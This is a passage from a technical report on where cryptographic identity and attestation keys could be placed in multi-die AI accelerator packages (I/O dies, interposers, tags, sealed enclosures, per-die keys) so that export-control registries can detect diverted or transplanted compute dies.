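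AMD still gave the package one public identity. *Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (2022) explains that every AMD processor of this kind provides a certificate for a chip endorsement key that uniquely identifies the processor. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) describes that key as a secret fused in "the die of the processor", though Naples had four dies. The active key was most likely in the master die. If so, a valid signature was direct evidence for only eight of the package's 32 cores.

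Since the second generation of EPYC processors, AMD has put the external interfaces on a central I/O die surrounded by compute dies. AMD's overview of the EPYC 7003 shows eight compute dies. In the EPYC 9005, each compute die has its own connection to the I/O die, which provides the memory controllers, the PCI Express lanes and the links to a second processor.

Public descriptions of the secure processor barely reflected the change. ServeTheHome, a server review site, observed that AMD used effectively the same slide to present it for the second generation as for the first. AMD's white paper on the fourth generation refers to an "integrated, embedded security processor", and *AMD SEV-SNP* places it on the "CPU die". Neither phrase specifies whether the processor is on a compute die or the I/O die.

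The secure processor very probably moved to the I/O die. One reason is that it starts before anything else. The open-source firmware project coreboot describes this sequence for a related family of AMD processors. The secure processor runs its fixed boot code, finds further firmware in an external flash chip, checks that firmware and runs it, all before the main cores start. It would be awkward to put that job on a die that depends on the I/O die for its connection to the outside.

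Second, the secure processor works closely with the memory controllers. In AMD's confidential mode, each virtual machine has its own memory encryption key. *AMD SEV-SNP* says that the secure processor loads these keys into the memory controllers over a hardware interface that the host's software can't reach. Those controllers are on the I/O die, which suggests that the secure processor is too. It could instead be on a compute die and send the keys over the link between dies, but AMD would have had little reason to build it that way.

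If the secure processor did move to the I/O die, identity moved away from the cores. *AMD SEV-SNP* calls the secure processor "part of the silicon, not a separable component". On Naples, it was inseparable from the eight cores on its die. In later EPYC processors, it would be inseparable only from the I/O die, which has no main cores. The move would have given AMD one obvious place for the key, however many compute dies there were, but removed the direct link between a signature and the cores.

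Later EPYC processors also changed the signing key. According to *Parma* (2023), which describes a system for confidential containers, the secure processor derives a versioned chip endorsement key from "chip-unique secrets" and the current firmware version. In simplified form,

K = F(s, v),

where s stands for the secrets, v for the firmware version and F for a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. An update changes v and therefore K, so a verifier can tell from the key's certificate which firmware version it belongs to. *Parma* does not say whether all the secrets come from one die.

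Customers have accepted a single attestation for the whole package. AMI (2023), a maker of boot firmware, announced a demonstration in which an external security chip would use SPDM to attest a fourth-generation EPYC processor before the operating system started. The EPYC example shows that a central root of trust is practical to manufacture and use, but it does not show that one would satisfy an export official.

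It also shows the risk of relying on one block, because if an attacker extracts the only key in a package, every die in it loses its identity. Werling and colleagues found flaws that let them run their own code on the secure processor. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* reports that other researchers had broken the attestation of AMD's early confidential mode, so that a provider with physical access could install malicious firmware.

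### Rubin's I/O dies

*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Rubin package as having two compute dies, each about as large as a single die can be, and an I/O die at either end. The smaller I/O die connects to NVIDIA's Vera CPU, and the larger one carries the NVLink connections through which 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data.

Both are I/O dies in the sense used here, but they seem to do much less than AMD's. Chu and colleagues describe them mainly as holding high-speed link circuits. They report that NVIDIA moved both the memory controllers and the I/O off the Vera CPU's compute die, but for Rubin they mention only the I/O. If Rubin's memory controllers are still on its compute dies, data can travel between the arithmetic units and the HBM without crossing an I/O die. Part of the usual argument for the I/O die would then fail, because neither I/O die could check how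 much work the compute dies were doing. The I/O dies also do not sit beneath the compute dies, so stacking would not support a signature from either of them.

It isn't clear which die would receive a verifier's challenge either. The challenge could arrive from the Vera CPU through the smaller I/O die, but ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) also lists a 16-lane PCI Express host interface, without placing it on a die. NVIDIA showed a floorplan in its Hot Chips talk, but ServeTheHome's account does not mention an identity key.

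Other coverage is no more specific. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* describes the two large dies and the link between them. Wccftech lists third-generation confidential computing, the first to protect a whole rack, among Rubin's features. TecnoAndroid reported that NVIDIA's fleet tool can attest Rubin. If so, Rubin must have a key, but none of these accounts gives its location.

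Rubin's identity seems more likely to be on a compute die. Putting the security processors on one of its I/O dies would require NVIDIA to rearrange the working design it used in Hopper and Blackwell, with little gain if the I/O dies contain mostly link circuits. NVIDIA may still find the older-process argument attractive in a later generation.

Makers could at least publish more about the block itself. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) presents an open design for a root of trust that companies can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. Outsiders can inspect its specification, circuit code and firmware, which is more than they can do with the secure processors in the H100. The company that builds Caliptra into a product still chooses which die holds it, so an open design would not settle where identity is held.

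Rubin's naming also shows how easily a registry could miscount. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA decided in 2025 to count every compute die as a GPU, so the rack was called "NVL144". In December it went back to counting packages, and the same rack became "NVL72". If Rubin has one active key per package, the rack can produce 72 separate responses, whichever name is used. An official who had registered 144 GPUs would wrongly conclude that half were missing.

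### The least controlled silicon in the package

The strongest objection to putting identity on the I/O die is that officials have less reason to track it than any other logic in the package. It has almost none of the processing performance that export rules target, and it is made on an older process. A package whose compute dies have failed may still contain an I/O die with a valid key and an unrevoked certificate. That die, or one left behind in a transplant, could keep answering challenges.

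The design of AMD's accelerators partly answers this objection. The compute dies (XCDs) need I/O dies (AIDs) to reach memory and the host, so anyone who moved a set of XCDs would have to find other AIDs to put beneath them, either from AMD's production or from other packages. The export rules may control AIDs only lightly, but AIDs are still scarce because they have no ordinary use outside an Instinct package. This answer is weaker for Rubin, whose I/O dies may be closer to replaceable link hardware.

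AMD could go further by having the I/O die check which compute dies it is connected to. For an MI300X, the process might work as follows:

1. After assembly, the factory reads the serial numbers of all twelve logic dies and records the list.
2. It stores a hash of the list, a short digest that changes if any number changes, in the fuses of AID 0.
3. At every boot, firmware on AID 0 reads the serial numbers again, recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one.
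4. The accelerator includes the new hash in its signed report.

In the notation used for the H100, the report would become

σ = Sign(k, n ‖ m ‖ h), with h = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ d₁₂),

where d₁ to d₁₂ are the serial numbers and H is the hash function. The verifier would compare h with the manufacturer's record. If an owner had replaced one XCD with another genuine one, h would no longer match. An empty position would also change it, provided that the firmware reported a missing die honestly.

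AMD could get a similar result by changing how the secure processor derives its key. If K were F(s, v, h) instead of F(s, v), a package with a replaced compute die would derive a different key, for which AMD had never issued a certificate. An ordinary signature check would then fail, and the verifier would not need a die list. The drawback is that a working accelerator would lose its identity if one serial number could not be read reliably.

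Both designs still rely on identifiers for the compute dies. A counterfeit die could repeat a genuine serial number, whereas a key in each die would let the I/O die request a fresh signature. This weakness matters less when an owner swaps one genuine XCD for another, because the replacement will have a different number if the factory has permanently written a unique one into each XCD. Checking serial numbers would be useful against the swaps that most concern a registry, as long as the firmware that reads the numbers is sound.

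AMD already has something close to the manufacturer's record. Its *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes a service that returns a signed hardware bill of materials for an individual device. Customers can look it up by public serial number, and AMD's driver uses the same term for the numbers of the AIDs and XCDs. The record includes the production lot, the wafer, the die's position on the wafer, and other details of the dies and package. A second function checks that AMD issued a record and that nobody has altered it.

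The service does not yet provide a signed die list for the MI300X. AMD states that it initially covers the company's silicon components, but does not name Instinct accelerators or promise that the record for one will list every AID and XCD. The service also authenticates only a document, so a customer can't use it to check which dies are in a package now.

AMD's documents describe an accelerator that reports its dies' serial numbers and a service that signs manufacturing records, but not a product that combines the two. Lazar's changes, Smith and Alla's slides and the provenance page do not describe an I/O die that checks its compute dies' serial numbers or signs the result. NVIDIA's published attestation claims also have no field for such a result. Either company may have an undisclosed internal check, but a verifier can't rely on one without knowing what it covers.

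An inspector at the data centre could already start the server from trusted software, read all twelve numbers and compare them with a list from AMD. A remote official has to trust the owner's driver to pass on the numbers accurately. If the MI300X's root of trust can read them, AMD might be able to add them to the signed report with a firmware update. The verifier could then check them against AMD's records, so accelerators already in use would not need a new hash in their fuses.

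## The case for putting identity in the interposer or the package

Makers sell accelerators as finished packages, and licences and registers usually count them that way. An inspector in a data centre could count packages but couldn't see which dies are inside. If the package held the identity, each key would match one line in the register, even if the maker changed the number of compute dies in the next generation.

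Putting the key in the interposer also makes it mechanically harder to ship the compute dies elsewhere while the site keeps answering. If the I/O die holds the key, the owner can leave that die behind and ship the rest of the model package, which will then need another I/O die. If the interposer holds the key, the owner has to detach both compute dies and mount them on a different interposer. Anyone who wanted to keep the interposer and replace all seven parts it joins would have to break every connection between them.

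The protection is weaker when only one compute die is replaced, because this breaks only that die's connections and a key in the interposer could still sign afterwards. The interposer's signature is also no more direct evidence of computing hardware than an I/O die's, so a verifier still needs a reason to believe that the dies are attached. To provide one, researchers have proposed logic in the interposer, a secret derived from its wiring, or a tag or seal around the dies.

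### An interposer with its own logic

In 2.5D integration, dies sit side by side on an interposer. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, proposed using an active interposer and placing the security circuits there. Their *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020) describes the design more fully, but it addresses a different problem from a registry's. The design is for a company that buys dies from suppliers it does not trust and has only the interposer made at a trusted factory. That factory can use an old, cheap process because the interposer needs little speed or density.

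Their example has 64 small Arm cores on four compute dies, plus four memory dies. The dies can reach each other only through the interposer, which handles each memory request as follows:

1. A core sends a request to read or write an address.
2. The interposer's port adds an ID number that is fixed for that port. The die has no way to change it.
3. A monitor in front of the memory compares the ID and the address with a table of permitted accesses.
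4. If no entry permits the request, the monitor drops it, returns an error and alerts a control core inside the interposer.

The fixed numbers stop one die from posing as another in the same package. They would not expose a transplant, because a replacement die at the same port would get the same number. Nabeel and colleagues describe no identity key that an outside verifier could challenge. They also assume a trusted operating environment and exclude physical attacks by end users, whereas for an export registry the owner is the main threat.

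A maker could adapt the design by giving the interposer an identity key and having it count the traffic to each compute die, as an I/O die could. In the notation used for the H100, the signed report might be

σ = Sign(k, n ‖ m ‖ c₁ ‖ c₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of data that crossed the ports of the model package's two compute dies during a timed task. This would work even in a package like Rubin's, where traffic between the compute dies and memory may never pass through an I/O die. The counts would not identify the dies that moved the data, so the maker would also need to store a list of serial numbers, as AMD could on AID 0, or put a key in each die.

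Nabeel and colleagues estimated the overhead of the security functions by laying out the circuits with commercial design software, using a 65-nanometre process for the dies and a 90-nanometre one for the interposer. The security functions increased the system's power use by 12.95% and the delay of its slowest signal path by 1.13%. They did not enlarge the interposer, because the dies on top already determined its size.

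*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work by an overlapping group, which added checks on the messages that keep the cores' caches consistent and reported an average slowdown of about 4% on a 64-core system. Programs with heavy traffic between caches slowed down more, so the slowdown may be larger in accelerators, whose compute dies move several terabytes a second to and from memory. The review also gives a power saving of 3.2% for a secured active interposer. This is consistent with the earlier power increase because the saving is relative to a passive interposer and includes the benefits of moving other circuits off the dies. The active circuits filled only 2.68% of the interposer, which limits the number of interposers lost to manufacturing defects.

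Passive interposers, like the one beneath the MI300X's I/O dies, have nowhere to store a key, and neither do ordinary package substrates. A maker could mount a small security die on a passive interposer, but Nabeel and colleagues reject this because all traffic would have to pass through that die and the maker would need a trusted source for both parts. The traffic problem hardly matters if the die is used only for identity, since an attestation report is short. But the security die would be another part that someone could detach and keep.

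Nabeel and colleagues cite working demonstrations of active interposers, and AMD uses active interposer dies as the base dies in its commercial MI300 series. The evidence for the security functions is weaker. The 2020 design ran only in hardware simulation, and the 2026 review reports no fabricated version. Williams and colleagues also leave secure boot to future work, so what they call a root of trust does not yet start a chain of checks at boot, whereas the H100's does.

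### A secret from delays in the wiring

An active interposer could hold a fused key like any other die. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) instead proposes using a PUF to derive a secret from the interposer's routing. The design needs a reconfigurable interposer, in which a grid of switches can send signals along different routes. Manufacturing variation gives two routes with the same layout slightly different delays. The interposer sends a signal down both routes, and a small circuit produces one bit by recording which signal arrives first.

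Enrolment takes place at the packaging plant, in an environment that the designers assume to be trustworthy:

1. A tester runs a signed program that makes the interposer race many pairs of routes. It repeats each race under different voltages and temperatures and keeps only the bits that rarely change.
2. The interposer hashes those bits into a digest, R.
3. Each die i computes a commitment, the hash Gᵢ = H(IDᵢ ‖ Sᵢ ‖ R ‖ t). Here IDᵢ is the die's identifier, Sᵢ is a secret in its silicon or a signature from its vendor, and t is a label for the enrolment.
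4. The interposer stores the commitments. A security module paired with the tester signs a record of the device, including its wafer and lot, for the designer's database.

When the package later checks a die, it goes through four more steps:

1. The interposer races its routes again and continues only if the results are stable.
2. It derives a value s for this session from R and other session data, and draws a fresh nonce n.
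3. The interposer and the die run a two-party computation, a cryptographic method for computing a joint result without revealing either side's inputs. The interposer supplies Gᵢ and R, while the die supplies IDᵢ and Sᵢ.
4. The computation rebuilds the commitment and compares it with Gᵢ. If they match, the interposer accepts the die and receives a token, H(Gᵢ ‖ s ‖ n), which it can log.

Checking each die against a stored commitment would catch a swapped die that a lone key in the interposer would miss. A genuine compute die from another package has a different identifier and secret, so it can't reproduce the commitment. This detection depends on the dies' own secrets, because all the delay elements are on the interposer and a new die on top should leave the races unchanged. The wiring secret ties the commitments to one particular interposer, so nobody can copy them to another. InterPUF is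 therefore partly a scheme with a secret in every die, like SAFE-SiP and AuthenTree, earlier designs from the same group.

The interposer can also check its own routing. It starts with two routes designed to have equal delay and speeds up the slower one, one switch at a time, until a signal on that route arrives first. The number of switches changed measures the original difference in delay. If someone later adds hidden circuitry to a route, that number should change. This check covers the wiring between the dies, but not the joints that attach them.

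An official in another country would get no direct benefit from this check, because it ends inside the package. Tashdid and colleagues do not describe signing the result so that an outside verifier could check it. A maker could not safely derive a signing key from R, since R leaves the interposer during enrolment so that the dies can use it. The interposer would need a separate identity key to sign a report of the dies it had accepted.

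All of InterPUF's published figures come from circuit-design software, calculation or simulation.

| Quantity | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the routing and PUF | 790 to 868 square micrometres, or 0.05% to 0.23% of five test designs | Circuit synthesis for a 14-nanometre process |
| Area of the encryption core in each die | About 7,000 square micrometres, or 0.48% to 2.02% | Same synthesis |
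| Power of the routing and PUF | About 0.01 milliwatts, or 0.005% to 0.072% | Same synthesis |
| Power of the encryption core in each die | About 0.24 milliwatts, or 0.13% to 1.83% | Same synthesis |
| Time to check one die | 5 to 30 microseconds | Calculated from the data sent and the link speed |
| Reliability (agreement when a bit is read again) | 98.16% | Five simulated chips |
| Uniqueness (share of bits that differ between chips, ideally 50%) | 46.48% | Same simulation |
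| Success of a trained model in predicting bits | 46.75%, no better than guessing | 8,000 simulated responses for training, 3,000 for testing |

Tashdid and colleagues' headline overheads of 0.23% for area and 0.072% for power leave out the encryption core that each die needs. On the smallest test design, the core raises the area overhead to about 2.3%. This would hardly matter for an accelerator, whose compute die can be more than 2,000 times as large as that design. The routing figure may also be optimistic because software estimated it for a 14-nanometre process, while makers usually build active interposers on much older processes, where the same circuits take more room.

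The simulation is weaker evidence about the secret itself. Tashdid and colleagues gave each simulated chip a different random starting value, so the differences between chips came from the software. The uniqueness figure suggests that the circuit preserves variation between chips, but only measurements can show whether real interposers vary enough. The number of usable bits is also uncertain. For a 16-by-16 grid, they expect 320 to 640 candidate bits, of which 60% to 80% would be stable. That leaves 192 to 512 stable bits, so the low end is below the 256 they want.

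Ageing and heat are a more serious problem for a device that may run near its thermal limits for years. A hash changes completely if one input bit is wrong. If each of 256 bits had an independent 98.16% chance of reading correctly, all of them would be right in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. To reduce errors, InterPUF discards unstable bits at enrolment and takes a majority vote over repeated races. It can also store extra data to help correct errors that remain.

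Voting works well against random noise, but not if years of heat have slowed one route more than its neighbour, because then every repetition gives the same wrong bit. A lawfully held accelerator could stop responding, and officials would struggle to tell this failure from a diversion. Tashdid and colleagues acknowledge that ageing needs tests on real silicon. They have not built a physical prototype, even on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to test a circuit. A fused key in the interposer would avoid the drift, so it is the safer choice unless a PUF can do something that fuses can't.

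One kind of PUF might work over a passive interposer. Tashdid and colleagues mention earlier work on PUFs that race signals from die to die through the solder bumps and the package's wiring. The circuits that measure the delays could sit in the dies at either end. The signals would cross the joints that someone has to break to transplant a die, so replacing a die should change the secret. This design fits the mechanical argument better than InterPUF does, but its sensitivity to those joints would make it harder to keep the secret stable as the solder ages.

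### A tag the size of a grain of sand

A maker could add a separate part to identify the package, leaving the dies and the interposer unchanged. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded such a part through its SHIELD programme. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014) asked for a "dielet" 100 micrometres on a side, costing less than a cent, that could authenticate an electronic component anywhere in the supply chain. The programme targeted counterfeits, such as used chips sold as new.

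*SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) describes a dielet, or very small die, built by SRI International, a research institute. It is 30 micrometres thick, and TSMC made it on its 28-nanometre process. Before the wafer is cut, the factory gives each dielet a 256-bit secret key and registers the same key with a server. According to *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, the dielet also holds a 64-bit identifier and draws its power by radio from a nearby reader.

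To check a component, an inspector holds the reader close to the package. The reader passes the identifier to the server, which sends a challenge. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its key, and the server compares the answer with its own calculation. The exchange takes one or two seconds.

The SHIELD server must keep a copy of every dielet's secret, whereas NVIDIA keeps only the public keys of its H100s. Anyone who obtains the server's copy could therefore answer correctly in place of the dielet. Another drawback for a registry is that the dielet can be read only at short range. An official in another country could get an answer only if someone at the site held a reader to the package or a server maker built one in.

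The main objection to a tag is that, like the security chip on an H100's board, it proves only its own presence. DARPA specified that the dielet would have no electrical connection to its host, which made it easy to add to existing products. But without a connection, the dielet can't detect whether the chip beside it works or has been replaced.

DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes a tag in the form of a dielet too fragile to remove intact, with unpowered sensors that record attempts to desolder the component, open its lid or take images of it. The fragility helps against a counterfeiter who wants to move a genuine tag to a fake part. The owner of a diverted accelerator may want to do the reverse, leaving the tag in place and moving the dies. Only the sensors would help against that, and they would have to cover the dies as well as the dielet.

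The physical evidence for SHIELD is better than that for the interposer designs. SRI embedded a dielet in a recess in a Xilinx FPGA's package, and Kane and colleagues show a successful authentication. Their poster and the 2018 slides include no test results for the tamper sensors or the fragile construction. The work therefore shows on real silicon that a tiny die in a package can authenticate itself, but not that it can detect whether the other dies are still there.

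Bernstein and colleagues also suggest building the dielet's circuit into the chip's own design. The circuit would then be inseparable from that die but would no longer identify the package independently. The maker of a multi-die accelerator would again have to choose which die holds it.

### Sealing the package

An enclosure takes the mechanical argument further by destroying the identity when someone opens the package. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* as part of flexHEG, a broader system for proving how an AI chip is used. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work. In their design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, all its memory and a "guarantee processor" that checks claims about the chip's work. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger deletion of the private key that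 signs those claims. The system could also disable the chip permanently.

For a registry, this would fill the gap left by a tag. A valid signature would be evidence that nobody had opened the enclosure since the factory sealed it, so the dies inside should be the original ones. The dies would not need their own keys or serial numbers, and the interposer could be entirely passive. The factory would still have to seal the right parts together and record which ones they were. Dies diverted before sealing would never have had the identity.

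Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare three kinds of enclosure:

- A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of opening to a later inspector. It is simpler to build and probably needs no battery, but someone has to visit.
- A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an attempt while it is happening and acts at once. A battery must keep its sensors working while the accelerator is unplugged, such as during shipping.
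- A PUF in the enclosure wall derives the key from the wall itself, for example from the electrical properties of a mesh of conductors. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements and so destroys the key, without a battery.

The last of these comes closest to placing identity in the package. The device derives its key from measurements of the intact wall, so damage that changes those measurements leaves it unable to recover the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key might take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks unless the design also includes faster sensors. The wall would also have the same problem with heat and ageing as InterPUF's wiring, since it has to give the same key for the life of the accelerator.

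Cooling restricts where the enclosure's wall can go. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from one NVIDIA B200 at up to 1,200 watts. A wall between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure also contains the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the boundary. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside. For liquid, one option is a closed loop within the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise describes removing heat without weakening the boundary as a research problem, and says that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work.

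The boundary could surround one package, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop because they need less adaptation to each accelerator, but a key for a sealed rack of 72 packages identifies the rack, so the register would count racks instead of packages. One failed package could also force the operator to break the seal, unless the rack has spare accelerators and can keep running without it. Sealing each package separately avoids these problems and lets the maker apply the seal early in the supply chain, but it is the hardest option to cool.

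Tamper-responsive hardware is already on sale, though not for accelerators. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. All four protect cryptographic processors. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters for export control because a smuggler has to open every package, and would lose money if each attack cost more than the compute dies are worth.

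## The case for a key in every die

If one part of a package holds the only identity key, the verifier needs some other reason to believe that the other parts are still attached, such as joints that are hard to break, a list of serial numbers or a sealed enclosure. A maker could instead give every logic die its own key. In the model package, the I/O die and both compute dies would each hold one, and a complete answer to a challenge would need all three keys.

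Putting a key in every die deals with the transplant that causes the other placements most trouble. An I/O die left behind at the registered site could still sign for itself but couldn't produce the other two dies' signatures. The keys also make location checks more useful, because if all three dies sign the same fresh nonce, the distance limit set by the delay applies to each of them.

Designers disagree about which dies should do the checking. In the more conventional arrangement, a lead die checks the others and reports the result. Some researchers object to relying on one die and want several to share the job.

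### Arm's hierarchy

The most detailed public design for a hierarchy is the beta version of the Chiplet System Architecture (CSA) from Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies (Arm, 2025). The CSA sets rules for dividing a processor into dies that different companies could supply. A chiplet is a die designed to work with others in one package. In one of the CSA's two layouts, compute chiplets contain the processor cores and a hub chiplet provides memory and I/O, much as in the model package. In the other, each main die has its own cores, memory and I/O.

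The CSA applies to systems that run an operating system on Arm cores. An accelerator die can join such a system as an extra chiplet, but the CSA does not cover a GPU built from NVIDIA's or AMD's own dies. For those products, it is useful mainly as an example of how a hierarchy could work.

Every chiplet with a security role contains at least one "trusted security agent", an isolated block of hardware. The primary agent, located in the primary hub, is the root of trust for the whole system and has a communication channel to each of the others. An agent first starts by itself, from local code or a default state. At the strictest of the CSA's three compliance levels, the agent connects during this first phase to the primary agent, which manages its security lifecycle. The lifecycle determines, for example, whether debugging access is open. The primary agent may also send boot code to agents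 on other dies.

The binding rules require little of a compute chiplet. It must store an identifier securely and enforce its lifecycle state, but its list of minimum functions does not include an identity key. The hub must also protect boot code that nobody can change, and in systems with Arm's form of confidential computing it must take measurements, derive keys and create the attestation token. A maker could apparently meet the minimum for compute dies by storing a number on each one, leaving the hub as the only die that can sign.

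Each chiplet also needs an identification register that the other chiplets can read. The number in it only has to be unique within the system, so a maker could number the compute dies 1 and 2 in every package it sells. Such numbers would be useful to firmware, but a compute die transplanted from another package could have the same number as the die it replaced, so the register would not reveal the transplant.

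The CSA's threat model goes further than its rules. It includes the goal of giving each chiplet a unique identity that nobody can impersonate, and suggests using a PUF with a scheme for registration and authentication. Arm leaves that work to the chiplet's manufacturer and the company that assembles the system.

Arm's threat model defines seven kinds of attacker. Those in scope include people who probe the connections inside a package and people in the supply chain who substitute a die before assembly. Attackers who physically invade a die, as someone might have to do to extract a fused key, are out of scope. An owner who replaces dies after delivery does not clearly fit any of the seven kinds, because Arm mentions substitution only for the supply chain, and its examples for attackers who open the package involve probing and disruption. A designer could therefore follow the model and still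 not plan for the swap that most concerns an export registry.

### What the wider standards require

Arm has since contributed a broader version, the Foundation Chiplet System Architecture (FCSA), to the Open Compute Project, a nonprofit that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. The Open Compute Project (2025) describes the FCSA as a vendor-neutral specification derived from the CSA. Arm intends it to work with any CPU architecture, which makes it more relevant to accelerators. Adoption is at an early stage. Cadence, which sells chip-design software and circuit designs, writes that its chiplet platform follows the CSA and should align with the FCSA "as it matures". The FCSA alignment is still only a plan, and the platform is for robots and similar machines.

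Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an industry standard for the links that carry data between dies. Version 2.0 added functions for managing the dies in a package, such as discovering them, downloading firmware and "various aspects of chiplet security". The UCIe Consortium describes the whole group as optional. Two dies can therefore comply with UCIe 2.0 and exchange data at full speed even if neither can authenticate the other. The priorities for version 3.0 seem to have been different. Siemens, which sells tools for testing such designs, lists the additions as higher data rates, recalibration during operation and better handling of management messages.

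Designers who want authentication can follow a diagram in the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023), which shows secure boot, firmware authentication and SPDM as layers of a device built from chiplets. SPDM between dies is thus an established idea, but each maker decides whether to include it.

### One boot of the model package

Suppose the I/O die in the model package is the lead die. Each of the three logic dies has an identity key and a certificate, and the I/O die also holds the public key of the maker's root. With SPDM, a boot might go like this:

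1. The security block on each die starts from its own fixed code. The arithmetic units remain off.
2. The I/O die and each compute die agree on an SPDM version, a set of functions and the cryptographic algorithms they will use.
3. The I/O die requests each compute die's certificate chain and checks it up to the maker's root.
4. The I/O die sends compute die i a fresh nonce, nᵢ. The compute die replies with Sign(kᵢ, nᵢ ‖ Tᵢ), where kᵢ is its private key and Tᵢ is a transcript of their messages so far. If someone altered the negotiation in step 2 to force a weaker algorithm, the two transcripts would differ and the check would fail.
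5. The I/O die compares the public key it has just tested with the signed die list for this package.
6. The two dies agree on session keys, which encrypt and authenticate their later messages.
7. The I/O die sends each compute die its firmware. The compute die verifies the firmware, runs it and returns signed measurements, mᵢ.
8. If every check has passed, the I/O die lets the arithmetic units start.

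Most of this is ordinary SPDM, and DMTF's specification also puts capability negotiation before identity authentication. Step 5 is an addition. SPDM lets the I/O die establish which component it is connected to, but the maker has to specify which components belong there.

When a remote verifier later sends its own nonce n, the I/O die could return

σ = Sign(k₀, n ‖ m₀ ‖ p₁ ‖ m₁ ‖ p₂ ‖ m₂),

where k₀ and m₀ are the I/O die's key and measurements, and p₁ and p₂ are digests of the compute dies' public keys. The verifier checks one signature and compares the two digests with the die list. This is convenient, but the compute dies proved themselves to the I/O die at boot, perhaps months earlier, and the verifier has only the I/O die's signature for the result.

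The I/O die could instead pass n to the compute dies and return three separate signatures:

σᵢ = Sign(kᵢ, n ‖ mᵢ), for i = 0, 1, 2.

With separate signatures, each die signs after the verifier chooses the nonce, and the I/O die cannot forge the other two signatures. An MI300X would have to return twelve, one for each logic die, but that is still a small amount of data, so a registry has good reason to prefer separate signatures.

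### Checking a secret without seeing it

A different line of research starts from mistrust between companies. One firm may buy dies from several vendors and have an outside plant assemble them. The firm wants to check each die, but a vendor may not want to reveal the secret that identifies its product to the firm, the plant or a rival's die.

Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025), in *SAFE-SiP*, propose using multi-party computation, the general form of the two-party method that the same group later used in InterPUF. Each die has what they call a signature, a secret pattern of bits that a circuit in the die generates. Unlike a digital signature, the pattern is the secret itself, so anyone who sees it could copy it. The process has four main steps:

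1. The vendor builds three circuits into its die: one to produce the pattern, one to disguise it and one to compute a hash. It gives the assembling firm reference values for later comparison.
2. When the finished package first starts, each die replaces every bit of its pattern with a random bit and a random label. A 0 and a 1 get opposite random bits, so an observer can't tell which is which. With κ as the security parameter, a pattern of W bits becomes W × κ bits, so 64 bits become 4,096 when κ is 64.
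3. The die hashes the disguised pattern. A trusted die made by the assembling firm evaluates the result and compares it with the vendor's reference.
4. The trusted die stores the accepted hashes in memory that can be written only once. At each later boot it compares new hashes with the stored ones and disables any die that fails.

Tashdid and colleagues rely on both fresh randomness and stored hashes, but do not explain how to reconcile them. If each die draws new random values at every boot, its hash should change and could not match the stored one. If it reuses the old values, someone could replay an earlier answer.

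The threat scenarios also differ from a registry's, because they cover dishonest vendors, assembling firms and packaging plants but not an owner who opens the package years later. Although *SAFE-SiP* hides each vendor's secret, it is still a hierarchy, because one trusted die makes the final decision.

### Removing the single checker

In *AuthenTree*, Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025) raise that objection to their own design, because an attacker who compromises its one trusted die controls the result for the whole package. They divide that die's role among several dies made by the assembling firm, which they call integrator dies.

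The integrator dies first authenticate one another. Each then holds only a share of the secret material needed to check the remaining dies, so none can approve a die alone. A die under test hashes its pattern with a fresh nonce and sends the result. If the check fails, other integrator dies repeat it over different routes through the interposer. Failure on every route points to the die, while failure on only some points to a bad connection. This distinction would help a registry, because a broken wire and a missing die otherwise look much the same from outside.

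It is less clear how well the arrangement tolerates losing an integrator die. Tashdid and colleagues describe approval by a threshold number of dies, which suggests some could be absent. In their experiments, though, leaving out any single share changed the final hash and made authentication fail. One broken integrator die might therefore make the whole package fail.

The group estimated the overhead of both schemes with circuit-design software for a 14-nanometre process, using the same five open-source designs. One of them, NVDLA, is a small deep-learning accelerator from NVIDIA. The *SAFE-SiP* figures below are for κ = 64.

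| Test design | Added area, SAFE-SiP | Added area, AuthenTree | Added power, SAFE-SiP | Added power, AuthenTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | 7.92% | 2.02% | 34.08% | 1.83% |
| NVDLA | 5.05% | 1.33% | 2.37% | 0.13% |
| RISC-V | 2.09% | 0.54% | 7.43% | 0.43% |
| Ariane | 1.91% | 0.49% | 4.67% | 0.26% |
| OR1200 | 1.84% | 0.48% | 4.12% | 0.23% |

*AuthenTree* needs less area than *SAFE-SiP* mostly because it drops the disguising circuit and keeps only the hash. Tashdid and colleagues report that it needs nearly 14 times less, but this exaggerates the saving because the *SAFE-SiP* paper lists every test design as about 3.7 times larger than the *AuthenTree* paper does. As a share of the same design, the saving is roughly fourfold.

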